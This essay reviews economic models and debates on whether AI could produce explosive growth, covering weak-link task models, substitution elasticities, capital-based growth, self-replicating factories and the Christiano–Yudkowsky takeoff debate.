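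Even this case would probably count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. The paper approximates the fast case with a single equation in which growth rises with income. There, output completes a four-year doubling about 3.7 years before the point where it would become infinite, and the first one-year doubling starts about 1.9 years before that point. Weak links spread the acceleration over decades, so growth passes through the intermediate rates.

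The distant future in these simulations is much less certain than the next few decades. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5, and growth in the slow case eventually exploded after about 178 years. In March they used 0.3, and growth no longer exploded but rose very gradually towards 19% a year. The forecast for 2040 hardly changed. The January version of the paper had income 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above in 2060, and some critics still quote those figures.

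### Unlimited software and idle workers

Jones illustrates weak links with the example of software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. He calculates that unlimited free software would make the country just 2% richer, because firms would still need offices, deliveries, nurses and everything else.

This calculation differs from the formula above only in assuming that the workers who used to do the task stay idle, which changes the increase to (1−*s*)^(−*e*/(1−*e*)). At *e* = 0.5, that gives 2% for software. If the freed workers and other inputs moved to new tasks, the gain would be 4%.

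For software the difference is small in absolute terms, but it grows with the share. Jones and Tonetti do the same calculation for machines doing all cognitive work, which they take to be half of labour's pay and a third of GDP. At *e* = 0.3, output rises by just under 19%, but half of all workers are left with nothing to do. If they all moved to the remaining labour tasks while the stock of capital stayed the same, output would rise by about 48%.

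Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, describes an even more striking version from the essay, in which AI replaces half of all the economy's inputs and GDP rises by 19%. That matches the idle-worker formula at *e* = 0.2. If all the freed inputs found new uses, output would instead rise to about 2.4 times its original level. Retraining so many people would take years, so the 19% increase is a better guide to the short run and the 2.4-fold increase to what happens afterwards.

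### Would AI repeat the past?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Optimists can accept that weak links exist and still argue that machines will take over the remaining tasks much faster than before.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this argument against a later version of the simulations, which uses an elasticity of 0.2. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much. Earlier machines did one job each, whereas modern AI systems apply what they learn in one task to others. Measurements by the research organisation METR also show a rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the post predicts that progress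 in physical work will follow.

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects robots with general abilities to arrive around 2030, and so expects AI to outperform people by about then at whichever of these tasks the economy needs to grow. On this account, most of the disagreement about growth is over whether such robots will arrive this decade or in the 2040s or later.

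According to the formula, at *e* = 0.3, growth of 19% a year from automation alone requires machines to take over about 11% of the remaining tasks every year, and growth of 30% requires about 17%. Historically, that rate was 1.7%, and in the computer industry it was about 4%. A tenfold acceleration may be possible for a technology that can learn many tasks at once, but it has no precedent in the data, and progress on software tasks is only indirect evidence about robots.

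Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour no longer limits output. That goes too far, because scarce energy can limit output just as scarce workers can, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the later limits. But machines can build power stations, whereas they cannot quickly increase the number of people.

The evidence for a low elasticity comes from a period when machines were less general. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3% recently. We would expect this if the elasticity is below one, because a task that becomes very cheap then takes up a smaller share of total spending. The decline is good evidence about the work computers have done so far, but it doesn't settle how many other tasks AI will take over, which is what the critics dispute.

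### From less than 1% to tenfold

Published estimates of AI's effect on output differ far more than the elasticity alone can explain. Many of them concern tools that make work somewhat cheaper rather than free. If AI cuts the cost of a share *s* of the work to a fraction *c* of what it was, and freed workers move to other tasks, output multiplies by

(1 − *s* + *s* × *c*^(1−*e*))^(−1/(1−*e*)).

When *c* is zero, this is the earlier formula. If the share is 40%, a 10% saving on that work raises output by about 4%, whether *e* is 0 or 0.5. Halving the cost of the work raises output by 25% when *e* is 0 and by 28% when *e* is 0.5. Making the work free raises output by 67% and 178%, respectively. For small savings, the elasticity barely matters, and the gain is roughly the share of work multiplied by the saving.

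The best-known low estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, uses this kind of multiplication. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Acemoglu combines evidence on which tasks generative AI could affect with estimates of the cost savings, and finds that productivity growth would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years, or less than 1% in total. Jones and Tonetti also cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes an even simpler calculation from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and their work is 60% of the economy, multiplying the two gives an 18% gain in output.

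Estimates of growth from AI can be low even if AI can affect many tasks. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of US GDP but will raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The 2035 gain is about what would result if all the affected work became 4% cheaper. The gains are small because adoption is slow and the savings are modest.

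Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* starts from a slightly smaller share and gets a far larger result. The study used the language model GPT-4o to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it classified 34% of them as tasks people could do remotely. The study then assumes that AI can do all this work as well as people, and that data centres run enough copies to multiply the supply of remote workers by 100 to 1,000. It also assumes that half of the displaced people move to in-person work.

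At an elasticity of 0.5, which the author considers pessimistic, US GDP doubles. The formulas above give nearly the same answer, since output would multiply by 1.5 if no displaced workers moved, 1.9 if half did and 2.3 if all did. At an elasticity of 10, GDP grows more than tenfold. Over a decade, a doubling takes just over 7% growth a year and a tenfold rise takes about 26%.

| Estimate | Work that AI takes over | Elasticity | Displaced workers | Gain in US GDP |
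|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | cognitive work, a third of GDP | 0.3 | stay idle | about 19% |
| Jones and Tonetti, January 2026 | cognitive work, a third of GDP | 0.5 | stay idle | 50% |
| Epoch AI, pessimistic case | remote work, 34% of tasks | 0.5 | half find other work | about 100% |
| Epoch AI, optimistic case | remote work, 34% of tasks | 10 | half find other work | more than 900% |

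Acemoglu and Arnon's estimates are far from all four in the table because they ask how much tools like today's will save, given how firms adopt them, rather than what would happen if AI did the work outright. An elasticity of 10 would change their results little. The four estimates in the table all assume complete automation of about a third of the economy, and the elasticity makes the largest difference among them. When it is above one, in-person work no longer holds back remote work, and output keeps rising as data centres add digital workers.

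Epoch AI supports a high elasticity using evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may reflect people who stopped working altogether. Epoch AI fits an elasticity of 12.9 to these data but cautions against trusting the exact figure. It also notes that GDP may have fallen so little because people could already do much office work from home. Its second guide is studies of skilled and unskilled labour, which mostly find elasticities between 1 and 3, though the true value is perhaps nearer 4.

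Neither kind of evidence covers a change as large as a hundredfold increase in digital workers. During the pandemic, nurses, drivers and farm workers mostly kept going to work, so the economy never had to replace their work with remote work. Ordinary shifts in the supply of skilled workers are also far smaller. Substitution may be easy at first but become hard once the remaining in-person work is mostly building, caring and transport. An elasticity of substitution as high as 10 therefore looks doubtful for a change this large, though US GDP could double even with the pessimistic value, given some success in moving people to new jobs.

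Doubling US GDP alone would raise world output by only about 25%, because the US accounts for about a quarter of the world economy at market exchange rates. For the automation of remote work to double world output in four years, most other large economies would have to automate at nearly the same time.

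## What happens to growth when machines can do all the work?

If machines did all the work, the task model's formula would give an infinite gain. Real output would stay finite because the economy would still have to build the machines. The number of machines, rather than the number of workers, would limit production, and growth would depend on how quickly the economy could add more machines.

### Output in proportion to capital

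Capital is everything durable that people make and then use in production, such as factories, vehicles and computers. Adding capital alone now brings diminishing returns, because a haulage firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh lorry. If the lorries drive themselves, and machines also do the loading, repairs and bookkeeping, twice as much capital can produce twice as much output:

*Y* = *A* × *K*

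*Y* is output per year, *K* is the stock of capital, and *A* is what each unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. Suppose the economy invests a share *i* of its output and a fraction *d* of its capital wears out every year. Capital then grows by *iY* − *dK*, which equals (*iA* − *d*) × *K*. If *A* is constant, output grows at the same rate as capital:

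growth = *i* × *A* − *d*

The world's capital is worth about three years of output, so *A* is currently about one third. If full automation left *A* unchanged, and the world invested 30% of output and 5% of capital wore out each year, growth would be 0.3 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 5% a year. The table shows what faster growth would require.

| Growth per year | *A* needed if 30% of output is invested | *A* needed if 60% is invested |
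|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 19% (doubling in four years) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| 100% (doubling in one year) | 3.5 | 1.75 |

Even if machines could do every job, output would take 14 years to double at today's ratio of capital to output. If the world also invested everything it produced, growth would reach only 28% a year. Full automation therefore isn't enough to cross the economic thresholds. Machines must also be able to produce more machines quickly.

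### How cheap the machines have to be

Robin Hanson built an early model of how growth changes as machines take over work in 2001. In his model, as summarised in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), intelligent machines are expensive at first and do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. Later they do most jobs, and growth rises from 4.3% a year to about the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at 40%.

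Trammell and Korinek give a simplified model, inspired partly by Hanson's, in which one machine can do everything a worker does. A firm buys the machine once the wages it saves are worth more than the return on spending the same money on ordinary equipment. The break-even price is

capital per worker × labour's share of income / capital's share of income.

Erdil and Besiroglu put US capital per worker at about $424,000 and labour's share of income at 70%, which makes the break-even price just under $1 million. This price rises as a country accumulates capital and wages go up, so machines that can do all work will eventually become profitable even if they never get cheaper.

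Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, without further technical progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if replacing one worker with machines costs less than $150,000 × *i*^(10/7), where *i* is the share of output invested. If that share is 30%, the threshold is about $27,000. By the same reasoning, for output to double in a year, the cost would have to fall to about $5,000. At costs between $27,000 and $1 million, firms would gain by replacing people with machines, but growth would stay below 30% a year.

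Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing hardware that matches a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, explosive growth requires investing only 20% of output. But the estimate assumes that a brain does about 10^15 operations per second and that AI software uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. If the brain does ten times as many operations, the hardware costs $150,000, and 30% growth would require investing all of the economy's output. Hardware prices had been halving about every two and a half years. If that continued, the cost would fall back to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies. Industrial welding robots cost around $100,000 each, so physical work might remain too expensive to automate after office work had become cheap to automate.

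### How fast factories can copy themselves

Another way to estimate *A* is to look at what factories need. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay revised in May 2026, uses US government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. It adds data on the buildings and equipment each industry needs and how fast they wear out. It then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if machines did all the work, technology stayed the same and all output went into expansion.

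If labour cost nothing and plants kept their present hours, such an economy would double in 1.1 years, much faster than the 28% annual growth that full reinvestment would give at today's ratio of output to capital. The main reason is that the US economy produces many consumer goods and services that don't help to build factories. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery's share of output rises from 1.1% to 17%, and construction's rises from under 5% to nearly 20%.

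The essay then adds more realistic costs. Robots at $30,000 each, and the computers to run them, lengthen the doubling time only slightly, to 1.2 years. If both cost ten times as much, it becomes 2.1 years. Poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays slow growth further, but running plants around the clock speeds it up again, so the doubling time is still about 1.2 years. Setting aside some output for consumption raises the doubling time to about 2.2 years, or growth of roughly 38% a year.

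Cheaper robots raise growth less in calculations from the industry tables than in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. In the formula, firms can easily substitute workers for equipment, so a cheaper artificial worker always raises growth. In the industry tables, each product needs a fixed amount of equipment, and even free workers can't make steel without a steelworks. These fixed proportions are probably too rigid, because engineers would look for ways around whatever was scarce. The true effect probably lies between the two.

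These growth rates also apply to an economy that has already reorganised. The United States would first have to expand its machinery and metal industries, which would probably take several years, according to the essay.

In Christiano's sum model, a machine economy that doubled every 2.2 years would produce a four-year doubling of world output but never a one-year doubling. In the essay's fastest case that includes all its costs and delays, every plant runs 168 hours a week, nobody consumes anything, and machine output doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. That still counts as a slow takeoff. Going straight to a one-year doubling would probably also take better technology, or machines that are much easier to copy than factories.

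### When technology improves too

Today, technical progress keeps growth roughly steady. In an economy run by machines, it would make growth accelerate, because better machines would also build more machines faster. Output growth would then equal the growth of technology, *A*, plus the growth of capital, and capital would grow faster as *A* rose.

Suppose *A* starts at one third and improves by 2% a year, with 30% of output invested. Annual output growth starts at 7%, reaches 30% after about 60 years and reaches 100%, a doubling within a year, after nearly 120. If *A* improves by 10% a year instead, growth starts at 15%, reaches 30% in nine or ten years and 100% in about 23. Growth is super-exponential in both cases, but the slower case reaches each threshold decades later. In both cases, output also completes a four-year doubling well before its first one-year doubling.

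In the *Y* = *AK* model, output rises exactly in proportion to capital, which would not happen if the supply of land or minerals were fixed. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which natural resources receive 5% of income and machines can do everything else. Long-run growth is then the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05. Technical progress of 1% a year, which supports growth of about 1.5% today, would support growth of 20%. That is fast enough for output to double in four years, but growth would level off at 20% instead of rising without limit.

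Their 5% share of income for natural resources is, if anything, high for the present economy. The actual share is lower, and sunlight brings energy to the ground more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Particular minerals or power supplies could still run short for some years, and the resource share might rise once labour was abundant.

### Automating production or research

In the scenario so far, machines replace people in producing goods and services, while technology improves at a given rate. If machines did the research instead and people were still necessary for production, the effect on growth would be less certain. Better technology would raise output, and more output would pay for more research machines, but new ideas get harder to find.

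According to Erdil and Besiroglu, this feedback makes growth accelerate if two percentages add up to more than 1%: how much a 1% increase in capital raises output, and how much a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology. Each round of the feedback is then larger than the one before. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that the research percentage is about 0.32% for the US economy as a whole.

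| What machines can do | Gain in output from 1% more capital | Gain in technology from 1% more research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | about 0.33% | 0.32% | 0.65% |
| Research and production, with a 5% resource share | 0.95% | 0.32% | 1.27% |

If only research is automated, the feedback fades. Trammell and Korinek find that long-run technical progress rises from about a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows 1% a year, technology improves by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. Progress could still be rapid for a while as the economy built up its stock of research machines, and this might bring forward the machines needed for production. The returns to research also vary between industries. In computer chips, they have been high enough to satisfy the condition without automated production, if chip research gained little from progress elsewhere.

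Automating both production and research makes growth accelerate greatly, and automating production alone makes growth fast even if technology improves slowly. Reaching an economic growth threshold therefore depends heavily on whether AI can build and run factories as well as make discoveries. An AI system could reach a very high capability threshold in science while human labor still limited most production.

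These conclusions rest on models that economists fitted to an economy run by people. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that institutions may explain growth better than the size of the workforce does, in which case adding artificial workers might raise growth less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes their review as a useful thought experiment with limited methods.

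### Growth before full automation

Rapid growth might begin before machines can do everything. In simulations with Epoch AI's GATE model, described in *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of them. The modellers had expected explosive growth but were surprised by how early it arrived.

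The task model helps explain this. If machines take over 30% of the work, output rises by 43% even when tasks are needed in fixed proportions. That is growth of about 20% a year if it happens over two years, but less than 4% a year over ten. GATE's high growth rates therefore depend on fast automation.

In a review for Epoch AI, Ben Golub asked for a better economic justification of parts of the GATE model, including its treatment of training and running AI. He also noted that the people who control AI investment don't take full account of its wider benefits or dangers, so they may invest very different amounts from the planner in GATE, who does.

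*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reaches a broadly similar result with another model. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and US growth rises to 15% a year. The paper presents this as an illustration rather than a forecast. Together with GATE, this scenario suggests that double-digit growth could come well before full automation, but only if firms deploy AI across much of the economy within a few years.

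### What could keep growth down

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine reasons why AI that can do nearly all work might not produce explosive growth. They think regulation, shortages of inputs such as land, slow automation, unreliable AI and errors in growth statistics are each unlikely to prevent it. They consider the other four very unlikely to do so: disappointing returns to research, people's preference for human-made goods, the modest effects of earlier inventions, and the laws of physics.

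Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about 50%, assuming human-level AI arrives. Many small obstacles can add up to a large one. If each of the first five had a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth and each of the other four had a 5% chance, all independent, there would be just a 36% chance that none of the nine prevented it. They expect the obstacles to be related, so that a world with one is more likely to have others, which raises the chance that a world has none.

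Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, ask about a nearer date. They expect AI's abilities to keep rising rapidly, but consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. Growth of 4–5% seems more reasonable to them, and would already double output in about 15 years. (Moll has also bet against US growth of 15% per person in any year through 2033, on terms published in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).) They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, but argue that it requires all of the following:

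- fast automation across the whole economy
- continued high spending on the goods that machines produce
- enough buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value
- explosive technical progress from automated research

Much of the argument depends on how fast automation happens. Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation would plausibly come at most about 30–40 years after AI's first large economic effects. That would leave time for explosive growth this century, but Moll and Imas could still be right about the next 15 years. If full automation raised output a hundredfold over 40 years, growth would average 12% a year, with most of the gain coming late.

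Regulation could add to the delay. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that Britain failed to keep its industrial technology at home, even though it banned skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers got around the bans from the 1780s to the 1840s. This suggests that valuable technologies eventually spread, but it is little evidence of whether they spread within 15 years. A better reply to Moll and Imas is that growth might reach double digits after only partial automation, as in GATE. If automating office work isn't enough, capable robots would probably have to arrive by the mid-2030s to leave time to build the new factories.

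GDP growth weights the growth of each product by its share of spending. If output of automated goods grows by 40% a year but these goods make up a fifth of spending, they add eight percentage points to growth. That share may shrink as the goods become cheaper, which would limit growth much as the weak links described by Jones and Tonetti limit production. People might spend more on land, or on services they value because a person provides them. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows how even a mild preference for human performers or carers could matter, since machines can multiply while each person remains one worker.

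Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall, partly because many other goods will also stay scarce. That does little for growth, because spending more on scarce land doesn't create more land. Erdil and Besiroglu have a stronger reply. Suppose a quarter of all tasks can be done only by people, and other goods are poor substitutes for what those people produce, with an elasticity of substitution of one third. Unlimited machine output in the remaining tasks would still make the economy eight times as large. If that took 15 years, growth would average 15% a year. They think 5–10% of tasks is more realistic, which would make the gains far larger. Spending on new machines also counts towards GDP. If investment is 30% of GDP and its real value grows by 40% a year, it adds 12 percentage points to growth, whatever consumers prefer.

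Demand could also fail if workers lose their incomes. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that an economy built on mass markets must decline under full automation because workers are also the customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why firms might not stop automating in time to prevent this. A firm that automates keeps all of the cost savings but bears only part of the resulting loss in demand, because its rivals bear the rest. In their model, this can push firms to automate so much that both workers and owners are worse off.

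cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, replies that AI companies could buy energy, machines and services from each other in order to grow. This is a good answer to the claim that growth needs human consumers, because investment is part of GDP. The money that firms save on wages also goes to someone, and owners of capital tend to save more of their income than workers do, which could raise investment. But companies still have to get through the transition. If falling sales frightened investors and cut investment from 30% to 15% of output, growth in the *AK* economy would drop from 5% to zero at today's ratio of output to capital.

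Losses from cyberattacks slow growth in a similar way to faster depreciation. Attacks that destroyed 2% of capital every year would reduce growth from 5% to 3%, or from 30% to 28%. They would have to destroy more than a fifth of all capital each year to bring explosive growth of 30% below 10%. It is hard to imagine direct damage on that scale continuing for long, especially if defenders also have powerful AI. Fear of attacks could slow growth more than the attacks themselves if it led firms to keep people in charge of important systems. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point about unreliable AI, which would in effect leave some tasks unautomated.

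Automated research is the easiest of the five assumptions to do without. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds a doubling time of about two years with no technical progress beyond what full automation requires, and Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for digital workers also holds technology constant. If 30% of output is invested, *A* needs to rise only from a third to a half for growth to reach 10%. Over the next 15 years, automated research may matter most for speeding up the development of cheap, capable robots.

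## Could AI far below human level make the economy grow rapidly?

The estimates for partial automation suggest that growth could speed up well before AI reaches human level. A system that fails at half of all cognitive tasks is far below human level, however good it is at the rest. Whether growth speeds up depends on what the AI is bad at, which can vary widely among systems far below human level.

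### What the AI lacks

Suppose an AI is worse than people at nearly everything but costs almost nothing to run. If it is only slower, its owner can compensate by running more copies. But extra copies often can't make up for a lack of skill, just as a thousand people who have never studied medicine can't perform an operation by working together.

Extra attempts help when people can check the work much faster than they could do it. If checking an attempt takes a tenth as long as doing the job and half of the AI's attempts are good enough, people check an average of two attempts for each success, and the human time needed falls by 80%. If only one attempt in ten is good enough, they check an average of ten, which takes as long as doing the job, so the AI saves no time.

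If AI did its share of the economy's work at 80% lower cost, and other sources added 3% annual growth, that share would have to be 45–55% for output to double in four years. If AI did the work at no cost, the share would have to be 25–44%. The lower figure in each range is for an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and the higher one is for fixed proportions.

An AI might instead be superhuman at some tasks and useless at others. Because of weak links, the share of work the AI covers matters more than how far it surpasses people at that work. If cognitive work earns half of all pay, as Jones and Tonetti assume, an AI that did only cognitive work would have to cover between half and nearly nine-tenths of that work to reach the 25–44% range.

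In research, the tasks AI can't do could limit how much it raises output. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports estimates by the economist Ben Jones and co-authors for AI that can do all non-physical research work. Output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where physical work would hold it back.

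Other systems handle single tasks well but do poorly on long projects. *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), collects evidence of this. On one set of professional tests, models scored 67% on self-contained tasks but 24% on workflows with many steps. In research engineering, they scored four times as high as human experts over two hours but half as high over 32–48 hours. Some of these results are one or two years old, and the length of tasks AI can complete has been rising quickly.

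People working with such systems would divide projects into tasks, check the results and fit them together. If this took a fifth of the time people now spend on cognitive work, AI could take over about 40% of all work. Output would then grow 1.9-fold over four years, just short of doubling, if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, or about 3.1-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5.

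### Christiano's argument from precursors

In the 2018 essay that proposed the four-year/one-year test, Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He expected this AI to produce almost as much growth, because developers try to make each system as useful as they can. If general ability makes AI much more useful, developers will accept higher costs or slower speeds to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak.

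Investors have a similar incentive to fund less capable AI first. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, a rival could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less capable AI that could still transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. Yudkowsky accepted that a precursor nearly always exists, but not that it must come years earlier or have much effect. A precursor can use similar technology yet be far less capable, or have similar abilities yet far less effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was only slightly worse as a reactor but useless as a source of power. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions.

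The number of neutrons in a reactor does rise before the threshold, but most of the rise comes very close to it. If each neutron leads to *k* neutrons in the next generation, and *k* is below one, then one neutron from outside leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total. That is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Above one, the total grows without limit. The amount of warning therefore depends on how quickly the builders increase *k*. Automation follows the same formula when the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, with *k* as the share of the work that machines take over.

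Christiano replied that large jumps mostly happen where few people are working on a problem. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered economically, and by then many more people were working on aircraft. Computer Go, for example, improved suddenly when DeepMind put a large team onto a problem that had attracted little investment. Christiano's best guess was that its AlphaZero program was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He didn't expect a similar jump in an industry where many companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

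But heavy spending on a field doesn't guarantee that anyone is following the best path through it. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built its Go program, but no other team with comparable resources was trying to build one like it. AI researchers could similarly be neglecting the best path in their own field.

In 2021 Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, might start with revenue below $10 million a year and then double it annually, which would give less than $320 million by 2026. Coding agents have since helped raise the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to about $131 billion a year. AI with serious weaknesses became valuable before superintelligence, as Christiano expected, but its value grew much faster than he guessed.

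### What chimpanzees show

Yudkowsky's main example of a precursor with little effect comes from human evolution. In his exchange with Christiano, he estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of their impact on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet the same brains were general enough for nuclear physics. A small change in an AI's design might likewise make it capable in many areas at once.

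Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. They are good at surviving as chimpanzees, which is little evidence of what a similarly powerful mind could do if engineers had designed it for work. Yudkowsky agreed that deliberately aiming for generality should change the path of progress, but he replied that this doesn't make the path smooth, and that a small evolutionary change did produce a great deal of general ability.

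They also disagreed about what the change was. In a conversation with colleagues, Christiano attributed most of the difference between chimpanzees and people to brain size, or to more of the changes already under way in primates. Yudkowsky objected that, in that case, evolution should have produced intelligence much earlier. Elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, and big brains would have been a smaller relative burden for large dinosaurs. Christiano replied that elephants mostly need big brains to operate big bodies, and that brain growth had been accelerating in both primates and birds long before humans appeared. Cotra suggested that general intelligence may not have helped most animals much.

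By the end, Yudkowsky said that his view didn't require a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans, since their common ancestor should already have had most of the necessary improvements. The example still shows that a small change in a mind can eventually have an enormous effect.

Human evolution is weaker evidence about how soon greater capability affects the economy. People with modern brains spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers, and output grew extremely slowly until they had accumulated knowledge over many generations. AI trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge. This supports Christiano's case, because even a weak system can be useful immediately, but it also means a newly general system could have large effects much faster than early humans did.

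### Would regulation keep weak AI out?

Yudkowsky also expected weak AI to have little effect on output because governments and institutions wouldn't let firms use it. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but testing and approval took far longer, so cutting the design time to an hour would achieve little. AI that could construct buildings would run into the same planning rules as human builders. A car that could drive itself in 99% of situations was almost worthless on existing roads. It could have been valuable in a new city with fenced roads and no other traffic, but nobody was building such a city.

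Christiano and Cotra expected growth to start in manufacturing, computer hardware, logistics and research, which face fewer restrictions and often don't deal with the public. Christiano had earlier given solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines as examples, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. He guessed that making and developing hardware and software would account for 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement.

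A sector that small has to grow very fast to double the whole economy. If everything else grows by 3% a year, a sector that starts at 15% of world output has to grow by 62% a year to double the total in four years. One that starts at 2.5% has to multiply its output by about 2.5 every year. A permissive country with a fifth of world output would need to grow by 53% a year.

But regulation would also have to be very broad to prevent a doubling. Suppose AI could do everything the rules allowed, and firms adopted it within four years. The rules would have to protect more than 56% of the work if the economy needed tasks in fixed proportions, or more than 75% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5. Restrictions on housing and healthcare alone wouldn't be enough, but slow approval in many sectors could prevent a doubling if adoption were also slow in the rest.

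In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that many weakly general systems might together raise growth to 10%, though he would see this as a sign that Christiano was right. He also described a way for crude AI to double world output in four years, by persuading voters on social media to accept open borders and more house-building.

Christiano is right that weaker AI will come first, and the industry's revenue supports his claim that it will be useful. His argument is weakest where he infers from this that world output will double in four years. For that to happen, AI must be broad enough to do a large share of the world's work, firms must adopt it within a few years, and much stronger AI must not arrive in the meantime. Yudkowsky's examples show that the existence of a precursor doesn't guarantee these conditions, but they don't show that the conditions are unlikely.

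### Machines that build more machines

Machines of limited intelligence could add the most to economic growth by working in manufacturing, because factories make the equipment for other factories. Self-replication doesn't in itself require general intelligence, since bacteria do it without any. Factory owners can also fence off an area and arrange everything in it to suit the machines, as Yudkowsky imagined for driverless cars.

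To close this production loop, machines would have to extract and refine materials, make and assemble every part, from motors to computer chips, construct buildings, supply power and repair whatever broke. Repetitive work in a fixed place is the easiest to automate. The loop would probably still need people to work on building sites, which all differ, to make unplanned repairs, to find out why a chip plant had started producing faulty chips, and to deal with suppliers and officials.

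Yudkowsky doubted that partial progress would have much effect, telling Christiano and colleagues that having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism wouldn't give even 10% of the impact. That is plausible for something that has to survive alone, but in a factory people can supply the missing 5%. If a machine takes 1,000 hours of human work to build and automation removes 95% of that work, the same people can build 20 times as many machines.

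But a fixed number of workers who spend 50 hours on each machine can make only a fixed number of machines a year. To keep doubling production, the factories must either keep halving the human hours per machine through further automation or recruit more people. A 20-fold increase is a little more than four doublings, so machine production could double every four years for about 17 years. An incomplete loop could therefore support rapid growth for a long time, until the remaining human work limited it.

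### Many specialised or mediocre systems

AI could also cover a large share of the world's work through many narrow systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating text or designing a component. Some services would help develop new ones. Together they could eventually do most work, even if no single system could. Fifty services that each took over 0.5% of the world's work would reach the 25% mark.

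Lukas Finnveden argued in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) that large numbers of weaker systems are likely to come first. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company with enough computing power to train a model can also run a great many copies.

By common rules of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token it produces. The computation needed to train a model on 10 trillion tokens could therefore run the same model to produce 30 trillion. At ten tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year, that is roughly 400,000 years of full-time work.

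The world has over three billion workers. Using AI to match the work of a quarter of them for a year would take about 1,800 times the computation used to train the AI, even if each copy worked as well as a person. Mediocre systems therefore need a great deal of hardware to affect world output much.

Firms may also be slow to adopt narrow systems. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that adopting AI is costly, so a firm is more likely to invest if AI can do a whole job than just one task. Suppose it costs $20,000 to reorganise a job that pays $80,000 a year. AI that does a tenth of the job would recover that cost in two and a half years, while AI that does the whole job would recover it in three months. A general model that handles many small tasks after a single installation could reduce this disadvantage.

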